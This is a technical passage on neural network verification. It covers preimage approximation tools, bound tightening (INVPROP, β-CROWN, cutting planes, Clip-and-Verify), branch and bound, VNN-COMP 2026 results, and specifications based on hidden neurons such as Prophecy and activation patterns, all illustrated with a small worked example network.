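Computing a preimage exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended the 2023 method into a tool that computes both kinds of approximation. On a network with 20 hidden neurons, trained to classify points by which of four parking lots they lie in, an exact method took 53 minutes on average and described each preimage with about 13 polytopes. PREMAP took 1.1 seconds and covered 94.5% of the preimage with four polytopes.

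PREMAP starts with the polytope for the whole box. It then picks the part of the box where the polytope misses the most of the preimage, splits that part in two, and computes new bounds on each half. The union of all the polytopes is a valid under-approximation at every stage, so the user can stop at any time.

Splitting the square helps because smaller ranges give tighter relaxations. With -2.5 in yB, we can cut the square at x1 = 0. On the right half, z1 and z2 lie between -1 and 2, so the upper line becomes (2·z + 2)/3 and the bound becomes 7/6 - (4/3)·x1, which is positive up to x1 = 0.875. The left half is proved entirely, so one cut raises the proved share of the square from 75% to about 94%.

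When a network has few inputs, PREMAP halves the range of one input at a time, after testing which input would help most. Images have too many pixels for that, so PREMAP splits on an unstable neuron instead. One part contains the inputs for which the neuron's pre-activation is negative, and the other contains the rest. The neuron is then stable in both parts and needs no relaxation. For ReLU networks, neuron splitting eventually makes every neuron stable and the polytopes exact, and Zhang and colleagues prove that their procedure for quantitative properties is then complete as well as sound.

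The other difference from ordinary verification is how PREMAP chooses the slopes of the lower lines. A verifier chooses them to raise the minimum of the bound, whereas PREMAP tries to enlarge the region where all the bounds are positive. Suppose yB has its original constant of -3.5, but the constant in yC is -1.5 instead of -2.5. The bound on the margin of A over C is then

0.5 + (k - 0.5)·x1 + (k + 0.5)·x2

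The bound's minimum is -0.5 for every slope k from 0 to 0.5, so by that measure all these slopes are equally good. But the bound is positive on 75% of the square with k = 0.5 and on 87.5% with k = 0.

To estimate the volume of a polytope, PREMAP draws random points and counts those at which every bound is positive. This count changes in jumps as the slopes change, so it has no useful gradient for an optimiser. PREMAP therefore replaces the count with a smooth function of the smallest bound at each point and uses that to improve the slopes step by step.

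Zhang and colleagues tested neuron splitting on an MNIST network with six layers of 100 neurons. They aimed to cover 75% of the preimage of the correct label within the set of changed images:

| Largest change per pixel | Polytopes | Share of preimage covered | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2 | 100% | 3 |
| 0.07 | 40 | 75.6% | 29 |
| 0.08 | 290 | 75.1% | 218 |
| 0.09 | 563 | 75.1% | 366 |

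An image has 784 pixels, so going from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the volume of the input set by roughly 10^52, which makes the steep rise in effort less surprising. Covering 75% of that volume does not protect against an attacker, who needs only one bad input from the other 25%.

In the same experiments, α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds on an MNIST problem with changes of up to 0.04. PREMAP took three seconds to find two polytopes that covered the whole input set, as far as sampling could show, so the "unknown" result was not evidence of a fault in the network.

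### The 2025 successor

PREMAP struggled with convolutional networks, which have many more unstable neurons. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with PREMAP2. PREMAP splits on the neuron that divides the sample points most evenly, whereas PREMAP2 chooses mainly by how much error a neuron's relaxation causes in the final bound. PREMAP2 also draws new samples when a part has too few left, and it skips the computationally intensive optimisation for parts that, judging by the samples, it can safely leave alone. When Björklund and colleagues switched the improvements off one by one, the new way of choosing neurons mattered most.

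The tests of PREMAP and PREMAP2 used traffic signs with a small rectangular patch, between 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 pixels, in which an attacker can set every pixel freely. The goal was to cover 90% of the preimage within ten minutes. On a convolutional network, PREMAP reached this goal in 36% of cases and PREMAP2 in 70%. The average time fell from 392 seconds with PREMAP to 204 with PREMAP2. On a fully connected network, the success rate was 50% for PREMAP and 85% for PREMAP2.

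The comparison on control tasks shows even larger gains but is less fair, because Björklund and colleagues made both tools split on neurons. For a controller called Dubinsrejoin, PREMAP covered none of the preimage in ten minutes, while PREMAP2 covered 46.5%. With input splitting, the original PREMAP had already covered 75% in about three minutes. So PREMAP2 is mainly an advance for images and other inputs with many dimensions.

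Björklund and colleagues used PREMAP2 to compute both kinds of approximation for a classifier with an extra score for outliers, which are inputs unlike its training data. The network provably treats every input outside the over-approximation of the non-outliers as an outlier, and accepts every input inside the under-approximation. The two approximations took 2.9 and 6.9 seconds to compute.

Both tools prove that every input in a polytope gets the wanted label, but they estimate coverage, the polytope's share of the preimage, by sampling. PREMAP2 therefore reports confidence intervals, which were less than one percentage point wide in most tests with 2,000 samples.

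*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) also gives up the proof for individual inputs. Its tool, RF-ProVe, uses randomised decision trees to propose boxes, then tests each box on random points. If less than a share R of a box had the wanted label, the chance that n random points would all have it is below R^n. For R = 99%, 688 points without a failure bring this chance below one in a thousand. This method scales better than a proof, but up to 1% of an accepted box may still have the wrong label, and nobody knows where. That is not enough to certify a particular input, but it may be acceptable for finding regions where a network needs more training. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) similarly builds a search for unsafe regions into training.

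### INVPROP and constraints on the output

A counterexample must lie in the input set, and at least one of its margins must be zero or negative. Ordinary bound propagation uses only the first condition when it bounds hidden neurons. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) presents INVPROP, a method that also uses the second.

Suppose we want a lower bound on a pre-activation z that only has to hold for inputs whose margin m is at most 0. We can choose a number γ ≥ 0 and compute a lower bound on z + γ·m over the whole box. When m ≤ 0, z is at least z + γ·m, so the bound also holds for z. Setting γ = 0 gives the ordinary bound. Every γ ≥ 0 gives a sound bound for these inputs, so an optimiser can search for a γ that makes the bound tighter.

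This completes the proof for the network with -2.5 in yB:

- The margin of A over B is at least 0.5 - x1, so z1 + γ·m is at least x1 + x2 + γ·(0.5 - x1).
- With γ = 0, the minimum is -2, as before. With γ = 1, x1 cancels, which leaves x2 + 0.5 with a minimum of -0.5. So z1 is at least -0.5 at every input where B ties with or beats A. The same is true of z2.
- With l = -0.5 and u = 2, the upper line for each neuron becomes 0.8·z + 0.4. The margin is then at least 2.5 - 0.8·(z1 + z2) - 0.8 = 1.7 - 1.6·x1, which is never below 0.1 in the square.

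Any input where B ties with or beats A would therefore have a margin of at least 0.1. But such an input has a margin of at most 0 by definition, so none exists, and the whole square gets label A. The plain bound left a quarter of the square undecided.

In a deeper network, bounds on early neurons now depend on bounds on later ones, so a single pass from the first layer to the last is no longer enough. INVPROP tightens the bounds repeatedly until they stop improving.

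INVPROP helps most when the input box is so large that it barely constrains the hidden neurons. Kotha and colleagues over-approximated the set of states from which a simple controller would run into an obstacle up to ten steps later. Their region had 1.46 times the volume of the true set, while the best earlier method gave a region about 4,000 times too large and took more than twice as long. In robustness tests the box is already small, and the gains were modest. Across four MNIST networks with 50 images each, α,β-CROWN proved 149 of 200 properties alone and 154 with INVPROP. On an object detector with 167,000 neurons, α,β-CROWN proved 48 of the 116 harder properties alone and 54 with INVPROP.

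INVPROP also needs a lot of computation in deep networks, because the amount grows with the square of the number of layers if it tightens all of them. For the object detector, Kotha and colleagues applied it only to the last two hidden layers. In the PREMAP experiments, INVPROP gave slightly tighter over-approximations on the parking task, but on Dubinsrejoin its under-approximation covered only 44% of the preimage in six minutes, while PREMAP's covered 76% in 13 seconds. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining PREMAP's splitting with INVPROP's tighter bounds.

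Later methods apply the output condition directly to the input set. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) shrinks the input set to one that provably still contains every unsafe input. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses linear bounds to shrink the box, then updates the bounds on hidden neurons without another full pass. In the example above, a counterexample would need 0.5 - x1 to be zero or negative, so the verifier can discard every input with x1 below 0.5. On the remaining strip, z1 and z2 are at least -0.5, the same limit that INVPROP found. These steps take little enough compute that Clip-and-Verify can repeat them every time a verifier splits the problem.

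## What can be done when the bounds are too loose?

For the small network with -2.5 in yB, the lower bound on A's margin over B is 0.5 - x1, which falls to -0.5, although the true margin is never below 0.5. INVPROP closed the gap by using the condition on the output. A verifier can also search for lines that give tighter bounds, add facts about the neurons that the usual relaxation leaves out, or split the problem into cases.

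### How the error builds up

At x1 = 1, x2 = 0, both activations equal 1, but their upper lines give 1.5. Each neuron adds 0.5 to the error, so the bound is 1 below the true margin. In any ReLU network, each unstable neuron adds to the error the distance between its activation and the chosen line, multiplied by the size of its coefficient in the backward pass. Stable neurons add no error, so the error is usually larger when more neurons are unstable.

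Wider ranges make each contribution larger. In the small network, doubling the side lengths of the input box doubles the largest possible error of each upper line.

Bounds get looser with depth because loose bounds on early neurons widen the computed ranges of later ones. Suppose the small network had another neuron with the pre-activation h1 + h2 - 2.2. Since h1 + h2 never exceeds 2, this neuron always outputs zero. But the upper lines only bound h1 + h2 by 2 + x1, which can reach 3, so the verifier must allow for a pre-activation of up to 0.8. It therefore treats the neuron as unstable and relaxes it, which can widen the ranges in the next layer. How fast the error grows depends on the weights.

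### Why exact answers are hard to compute

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying neural networks is NP-complete. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer and simple specifications.

A short construction shows why. Take a logical formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and ask whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. This is a standard NP-complete problem. A network with one hidden layer can encode it, using one input between 0 and 1 for each variable:

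- For the clause above, the network adds 1 - ReLU(c - a - b) to its output. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this term is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. It never exceeds 1.
- For each variable a, the network subtracts a - ReLU(2·a - 1). This term is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

The output can reach the number of clauses only if the formula has a solution. So a verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays below that number could also solve every problem in NP quickly.

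The 2021 paper also attributes the difficulty to the ReLU neurons rather than the input values. Once the right mode for each neuron is known, the remaining problem is a linear program, in which a linear formula is minimised under linear constraints. Solvers can do this efficiently.

### Optimising the slopes

α-CROWN treats the slopes k of the lower lines as adjustable numbers between 0 and 1 and improves them by gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves each slope in the direction that raises the bound.

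For example, with the original constant in yC, CROWN's choice of k = 1 gave A's margin over C a minimum of 1.5 - 2k = -0.5. With a step size of 0.2, the first step lowers k to 0.6 and raises the minimum to 0.3, which completes the proof. The second step lowers k to 0.2 and gives the best possible value, 0.5. In deeper networks the slopes also affect the bounds on hidden neurons, and α,β-CROWN optimises those bounds together with the final one.

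This doesn't help with A's margin over B. Both activations have negative coefficients there, so the bound uses only upper lines and contains no slope to adjust.

### The convex barrier

A slower method keeps all three sides of the triangle around every unstable ReLU and solves the resulting linear program exactly. For given ranges l and u, no choice of slopes can give a tighter bound. Yet it also gives -0.5 for A's margin over B, because at x1 = 1, x2 = 0 each triangle includes an activation of 1.5, and setting both activations to 1.5 produces that margin.

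Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this limit applies to a large class of verifiers, including CROWN, DeepPoly and Neurify. They also proved that it applies to methods that replace the equations between layers with penalty terms. The best bound these methods can give is the same, even though they keep each ReLU exact.

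To test how much the limit matters in practice, Salman and colleagues used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best possible bounds of this kind for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The bounds were only slightly better than those of a fast existing method. The smallest change an attack found that altered the label was still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest change they could certify. The smallest change that can alter the label lies between these two sizes, so part of the gap may be due to the attack. But comparisons with an exact solver also showed a large gap, so better lines around each ReLU would not be enough to close it.

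### Using a neuron's inputs

The barrier applies to relaxations that bound each activation using only its pre-activation z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) avoids it by bounding the activation in terms of the separate inputs to the neuron's weighted sum. For h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), its formula gives two upper bounds, 1 + x1 and 1 + x2. The usual upper line, 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1, is the average of these, so the smaller of the two bounds is never looser than the line and usually tighter.

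For h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2), the upper bounds are 1 + x1 and 1 - x2. The verifier can now use 1 + x2 for h1 and 1 - x2 for h2:

2.5 - h1 - h2 ≥ 2.5 - (1 + x2) - (1 - x2) = 0.5

This is the true minimum, and it proves that A beats B everywhere in the square. In later layers the method is no longer exact, because it assumes that a neuron's inputs can vary independently within their ranges.

The number of these upper bounds can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and a neuron with 20 inputs can have more than 1.8 million. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues therefore add bounds only when they need them. For any point in the relaxation, they can find the bound it violates most in time proportional to the number of inputs. Their fast version, which uses backward substitution, proved more properties than the best possible method within the barrier.

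### Bounds on several neurons together

Another way past the barrier is to bound a combination of activations. In the small network, h1 and h2 can each reach 2, but their sum can't exceed 2. Adding h1 + h2 ≤ 2 to the linear program excludes the false solution with both activations at 1.5 and raises the margin's bound to 0.5. Such an inequality is called a cutting plane, or cut. It removes part of the relaxation, but every real input still satisfies it.

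The verifier still has to find useful combinations of neurons and prove limits for them. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, do this by checking the possible modes of a few neurons. For h1 + h2, there are four cases. The sum is 2·x1 when both neurons are active, z1 when only the first is active, z2 when only the second is active, and 0 when neither is. Its largest value is 2 in the first three cases and 0 in the last, so 2 is a valid limit in every case.

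Bounding combinations of activations for every group of neurons takes too long, so Shmuel and Katz pick two or three neurons from one layer. They choose them using a score that estimates how much the neurons' relaxation loosens the output bounds. Two neurons give four combinations to bound, three give 20 and four would give 72. A linear programming solver then uses the new bounds to tighten the ranges of other neurons. They run the whole procedure only at the start of verification, because repeating it would take too long.

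They added the method to Marabou, an established verifier, and tested it on 344 robustness questions about small MNIST networks, with a limit of almost four hours for each:

| Joint bounds | Questions solved | Average time per solved question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 202 | 751 seconds |
| For a few chosen neurons | 301 | 619 seconds |
| For nearly all unstable neurons | 94 | 4,622 seconds |

About two thirds of the improvement from 202 to 301 came from a single network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the number solved rose from 33 to 98. On a network with multiplication and softmax operations, using joint bounds almost everywhere worked best, solving all 36 questions compared with 29 for the partial method. So the right number of joint bounds depends on the network.

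α,β-CROWN also uses cuts. One of its components, GCP-CROWN, can take them from a general integer programming solver, while a later one, BICCOS, infers them from the cases that the verifier examines during branch and bound.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound makes a verifier complete for ReLU networks by splitting the problem until the bounds are tight enough. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe the standard procedure:

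1. Compute a lower bound on the margin with an incomplete verifier.
2. If the bound is positive, this case is proved.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron and create two new cases, one where its pre-activation is negative or zero and one where it is positive or zero.
4. Repeat for each new case. The property holds when every case is proved.

In practice, verifiers also search for counterexamples as they split. The procedure must end because each split fixes another neuron's mode, but n unstable neurons may require up to 2^n final cases.

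For A's margin over B in the small network, three final cases are enough:

- If z1 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0 and the margin is 2.5 - h2. The upper line for h2 gives the bound 1.5 - 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, with a minimum of 0.5.
- If z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0, the margin is exactly 2.5 - z1 - z2 = 2.5 - 2·x1, with a minimum of 0.5.
- If z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0, the margin is exactly 2.5 - z1 = 2.5 - x1 - x2, with a minimum of 0.5.

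The second split is necessary because, with only z1 ≥ 0 fixed, the bound is 1.5 - 1.5·x1 - 0.5·x2, which still falls to -0.5 at x1 = x2 = 1. A single split may therefore not improve the bound on one side, and the choice of neuron matters a great deal in a large network. Verifiers usually estimate how much each split would raise the bound and choose the neuron with the highest estimate.

### Split constraints and β-CROWN

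Fixing a neuron's mode makes its relaxation exact and also restricts the inputs, but plain backward substitution does not use this restriction. In the case z1 ≥ 0, for example, h1 = z1, and the upper line for h2 gives the bound 1.5 + 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 on A's margin over C. The minimum of this bound over the square is -0.5, at x1 = x2 = -1. But z1 is -2 at that point, so the point is outside the case z1 ≥ 0.

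β-CROWN includes the restriction by means of a multiplier. Because z1 is never negative in this case, subtracting β·z1 for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the bound, so the result is still sound. The new bound is

1.5 + (0.5 - β)·x1 + (1.5 - β)·x2

Its minimum over the square is 1.5 - |0.5 - β| - |1.5 - β|. With β = 0, this is -0.5. Any β from 0.5 to 1.5 raises it to 0.5, which proves the case. INVPROP's γ works in the same way, with a margin in place of the pre-activation.

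Each split gets its own multiplier, and the verifier can improve the multipliers and slopes together by gradient ascent. It still only has to concretise the linear bound over a box, which a graphics processor can do for many cases at once.

### Clip-and-Verify

Most verifiers use the split constraints only for the final bound. They compute the ranges of hidden neurons once, before splitting, because recomputing them for every case takes too long. As a result, the relaxations of the remaining unstable neurons stay looser than necessary, and the verifiers have to split more often.

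*Clip-and-Verify* also updates these ranges. Besides shrinking the input box, it uses a more precise method called complete clipping. The verifier stores the linear bounds on hidden neurons from its first pass, then minimises or maximises them over only the inputs that satisfy the new constraints. With one constraint, there is only one multiplier, and the method can find its best value exactly. In the example above, the minimum is a piecewise linear function of β that bends only at 0.5 and 1.5, so checking those two points is enough. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time, which was nearly as accurate as a linear programming solver and about 880 times faster.

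Complete clipping reduced the number of cases from 142 million to 5.3 million on a benchmark about the stability of neural controllers, and from 7.2 million to 1.5 million on ACAS Xu. Time fell proportionally less, from 115 to 84 seconds on the first benchmark and from 281 to 169 seconds on ACAS Xu. On a third benchmark, about networks used in computer systems, complete clipping halved the number of cases but increased the total time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. Shrinking the box alone took 1,194 seconds there.

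Clipping was most useful for very hard problems. For a controller of a simulated quadrotor drone, α,β-CROWN did not finish in three days without clipping, but finished in about 22 hours with complete clipping.

For image classifiers, clipping and cuts work well together. The table below shows how many properties each combination proved on four competition benchmarks. The last column gives an upper limit on the number that any sound verifier could prove.

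| Benchmark | β-CROWN | BICCOS | Clip-and-Verify with BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVAL22 | 20 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 60 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

### Choosing where to split

For networks with few inputs, verifiers often halve the range of one input instead, as PREMAP does. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, give an example where this never succeeds. Their network computes x + ReLU(y - x), which is the larger of x and y, for inputs between 0 and 1. The output therefore never exceeds 1. But however often the verifier halves the ranges, there is always a small box at the corner x = y = 1 where y - x can have either sign. The upper bound there stays slightly above 1. (If the required limit were 1.01, halving would eventually work.)

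Cutting the square along the diagonal x = y solves the problem, because the output is y on one side and x on the other. Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, takes such cuts from the linear bounds on unstable neurons. It then changes to coordinates in which one axis is perpendicular to the cut, so that ordinary bound propagation can use the new limits.

On ACAS Xu, DCut needed fewer cases than ReluVal in 93.5% of the problems. In one, it proved the property with about 17,500 cases, compared with 622,000 for ReluVal. But it was faster in only 11.6% of the problems, because it has to solve linear programs to find the new limits. Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with no verifier newer than ReluVal, which dates from 2018, so their results don't show whether such cuts would help newer verifiers.

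Ren and colleagues save time by skipping intermediate steps. Along a sequence of splits, the bound usually rises until it becomes positive. In four of their five networks, the bound never fell in at least 97% of the sequences, and in the fifth it never fell in 72%. Their tool therefore applies several splits at once, then searches back for the earliest point at which the bound is positive. On 500 problems with MNIST and CIFAR-10, this reduced the average time by 17% to 30%.

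### What verifiers could solve in 2026

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 questions. Thirteen tools took part. α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025, when NeuralSAT and PyRAT took the next two places according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 results of the first five tools and of SuperSimple, which came ninth, were as follows:

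| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Share of questions solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 59.0% |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% |

The ranking weights all benchmarks equally and deducts points for wrong answers, so it doesn't exactly follow the number of solved questions. Vibecheck was new in 2026. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

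SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that Ladner and colleagues included as a baseline, runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits the problem. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but proved only 27% as many properties. Its basic implementation may explain some of this difference, but the results suggest that splitting and cuts matter much more for proving properties than for finding counterexamples.

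α,β-CROWN left 209 questions unsolved, a figure that includes errors and "unknown" answers as well as timeouts. Most of them were about image classifiers:

| Benchmark | Questions | Unsolved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformers | 200 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 40 |
| CORA (fully connected image classifiers) | 180 | 28 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 23 |
| Networks trained for certification | 60 | 22 |
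| The other 19 benchmarks | 2,533 | 19 |

The organisers deliberately made the benchmark of networks trained for certification hard by including, among its 60 questions, 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. The difficulty of the Vision Transformer benchmark is harder to explain by question selection or network size. Those networks have only about 70,000 parameters, whereas α,β-CROWN solved all 18 questions about VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 Vision Transformer questions, 77 more than any other tool. No tool found a counterexample that contradicted ACT's results, but the competition doesn't yet require proofs that others can check.

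## Can conditions on hidden neurons guarantee a label?

In the proofs so far, the verifier starts with a set of inputs and bounds the neurons on that set. For images, the set is usually a small box around one image, and such boxes contain very few of the images a network will be given in use. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* that boxes around known MNIST images contained none of the test images, even when every pixel could change by up to 0.2.

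One can also look for hidden neuron values that guarantee a label. Two pictures of a 7 may differ in hundreds of pixels and still produce similar features in the later layers, so a single condition on those features might cover both.

Such a condition is a rule of the form "if certain neurons at layer l are above or below certain thresholds, the label is c." In the small network, the rule "if h1 ≤ 1.5 and h2 ≤ 1.9, the label is A" is true. Under these bounds, A's margin over B, 3.5 - h1 - h2, is at least 0.1. Its margin over C, 2.5 + h1 - h2, is at least 0.6 because activations are never negative. This proof uses only the classifier head, so the rule holds for every pair of inputs, including those outside the square.

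### Learned rules and proved rules

That rule was easy to find because only one linear layer follows the hidden neurons. In a large network, nobody can find suitable thresholds by reading the weights, so researchers look for them in data. A rule found this way fits the data but may be false for other inputs.

The small network with -1.5 in yB, which gives label B to part of the square, shows the difference. Here are its activations and labels for six inputs:

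| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| 0 | -0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | A |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | B |
| 1 | -0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | B |

The rule "if h1 ≤ 1 and h2 ≤ 1, the label is A" is correct for all six of these inputs but false in general. At x1 = 1, x2 = 0, both activations equal 1, so yB is 0.5 and the label is B.

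A smaller region does allow a proof. Among the four inputs that meet the rule, h1 ranges from 0 to 0.5 and h2 from 0 to 0.8. Within the box formed by these ranges, A's margin over B is at least 1.5 - 0.5 - 0.8 = 0.2, and its margin over C is at least 1.7, so every input whose activations lie in the box gets label A. The learned rule also admits activations outside the box, which this proof doesn't cover.

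### Prophecy

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a method that finds such rules automatically. Their rules only specified whether a neuron is on (its activation is positive) or off (its activation is zero). In the table above, such rules can't separate the third input from the fifth, because both neurons are on for both inputs. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, turned the method into a tool that also allows other thresholds. It works as follows:

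1. Run the network on a large set of inputs. Record the activations at one layer and the resulting labels.
2. Train a decision tree on these records. The tree repeatedly splits the inputs by comparing one neuron's activation with a threshold.
3. Take each path through the tree that ends in a group with a single label. The comparisons along the path form a rule for that label.
4. Count the training inputs that meet each rule, which is the rule's support. For the label of interest, choose the rule with the most support.
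5. Find the smallest and largest value of every input and of every neuron in the layer among those supporting inputs. This gives two boxes, one around the inputs and one around the activations.
6. For each rival label, ask the verifier Marabou whether any input within both boxes gives the rival a higher score than the wanted label.

If Marabou finds no such input for any rival, the proof is complete. If it finds a counterexample or runs out of time, Prophecy narrows the region, first by fixing the layer's activations at the values that one supporting input produces and then, if necessary, by fixing the input as well.

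This narrowing guarantees that the procedure ends with a proof, but the proof may be trivial. Fixing the activations of a whole layer fixes the label, because the later layers compute the scores from those activations alone. The last step leaves a single image, and running the network once would give its label. The 2019 method narrowed its rules less. It first added the on/off states that all supporting inputs shared, then the states of every neuron in the layer for one supporting input. If the proof still failed, it discarded the rule.

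### What Prophecy proved on MNIST

The 2025 tests used a small convolutional network that ends in two dense layers, one with 32 neurons and one with 10. For the digit 5, the chosen rule sets limits on all ten neurons in the last layer, and 4,332 training images meet it. Marabou ruled out the other nine labels in 15 seconds.

This was probably an easy case, because the last layer has as many neurons as there are digits, so its values are presumably the class scores. Even then, the rule alone would not guarantee the label, because it requires neuron 5 to exceed 2,202.6 but allows neuron 9 to reach 2,664. The proof must also depend on the limits that the two boxes impose.

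For the digit 2, the rule fixes the on/off states of neurons in the 32-neuron layer, and 917 training images meet it. In 20 minutes, Marabou proved that none of the digits 4 to 9 can score higher than 2 within the boxes, but it ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3, so the guarantee is partial. There is also reason to doubt the full rule, since about 5% of the test images that met it were either not twos or were twos that the network mislabelled.

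Neither proof covers every image that meets its rule. The input box limits each pixel to the range of values it takes in the supporting images. If a pixel near the edge is black in all 4,332 of them, a new image of a 5 with a faint grey speck there lies outside the box, even if it meets the rule.

### How unproved rules can fail

Gopinath and colleagues also applied Prophecy to CLIP, a large model that can classify an image by choosing the caption that fits it best. They recorded 263,168 activations for each of 497 pictures of cars and trucks. They then looked for rules that predict whether CLIP classifies a picture correctly, but didn't try to prove them.

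CLIP correctly classified every training picture that met the best rule for predicting correct classification. Among the test pictures, it correctly classified 69 of the 103 that met the rule, or 67%. This was no better than its accuracy on all the test pictures, which was also 67% (100 of 149). With hundreds of thousands of activations and only 348 training pictures, a decision tree can easily find thresholds that separate the pictures by chance.

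Unproved rules can still be useful where occasional errors are acceptable. In 2019, Gopinath and colleagues used them to speed up an MNIST network. When an image satisfied a rule at an early layer, they returned the rule's label and skipped the remaining layers. This cut computing time by 22% and reduced accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%. The repair tool NNrepair uses Prophecy's rules as descriptions of correct behaviour.

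### Rules as steps in a longer proof

A proved rule can also split a hard verification problem in two. To prove that all inputs in a set get label c, one can first prove that they all satisfy a rule at some middle layer, then prove that the rule implies c. The first proof involves only the layers before the rule.

Gopinath and colleagues tried this on one of the ACAS Xu networks, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. At the fifth layer they found a rule for "clear of conflict" that 109,417 of their 384,221 inputs met. Reluplex could not prove the rule as it stood. To use it in a longer proof, they had to fix 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. This made the rule stricter, so the count of 109,417 applies to the learned rule and not to the one they proved.

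With this stricter rule, they proved a property about distant aircraft in seven minutes, compared with 31 minutes for a direct proof. For two larger input sets, no single rule covered all the relevant inputs, so they divided the sets into many parts and checked these in parallel. A direct proof for one of the two sets had timed out after 12 hours. With that set divided, the first stage took an hour and the longest remaining job took two hours and ten minutes. Since many jobs ran at once, these times don't show how much total computing the method saved.

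### Neural activation patterns

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) uses the on/off states of neurons from all hidden layers together. A neural activation pattern lists some neurons that must be on and some that must be off, and leaves the rest free. An input follows the pattern if every listed neuron is in the required state.

To find a pattern for a digit, they count how often each neuron is on for the training images of that digit. They choose a share δ, such as 99%. A neuron goes on the "on" list if it is on for at least that share of the images, and on the "off" list if it is off for at least that share. Lowering δ puts more neurons on the lists, which makes the pattern stricter. For the digit 1, with 1,135 test images, the effect was as follows:

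| δ | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 | 99% |
| 99% | 959 | 84% |
| 95% | 456 | 40% |
| 90% | 126 | 11% |

For δ = 99%, Marabou proved that every possible image that follows the pattern gets label 1. The proof needs no box around known images, so it covers all 959 test images. The pattern for δ = 100% was too loose to guarantee the label, because even within a distance of 0.2 per pixel from one image of a 1, Marabou found images that follow the pattern and get another label.

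Patterns can also be combined with the usual boxes. Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST images for which small pixel changes were known to alter the label. When they also required the changed images to follow the patterns for δ = 99%, they proved six of the seven safe for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The harmful changes still exist, so the network is no more robust than before, but they produce images that don't follow the pattern. An operator would have to check whether each new image follows the pattern and treat those that don't with suspicion.

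Checking whether an image follows a pattern requires running it through all the hidden layers, and by then the label is almost computed, so the pattern adds little information about a single image. A box around an image, by contrast, guarantees the labels of neighbouring images without running them. The proof for a pattern is more useful as a statement about the whole network, for example that no image with the activations typical of a 1 gets any other label. As with all these certificates, the guaranteed label is the one the network assigns, which may be wrong. Geng and colleagues show a test image that follows the verified pattern for 1 but has the true label 7.

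### Minimal patterns

Many of the conditions in such a pattern are unnecessary, and each one excludes some images. Geng and colleagues (2024) therefore look for minimal patterns, from which no condition can be dropped without losing the proof. In the small network with -1.5 in yB, the pattern "h1 off and h2 off" guarantees label A and is minimal. Dropping the condition on h2 would admit the input x1 = 0.7, x2 = -1, which gets label B, and dropping the condition on h1 would admit x1 = 0.7, x2 = 1, which also gets label B.

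Their simplest method, Coarsen, starts with a pattern that Marabou has proved. It drops one neuron and asks Marabou to prove the looser pattern. If the proof succeeds, the neuron stays out, and otherwise it goes back in. One pass through the neurons is enough, because a neuron that was needed in a stricter pattern is still needed after others have gone. (Coarsen also keeps a neuron if Marabou gives no answer within five minutes, so the result may contain a few neurons it could do without.)

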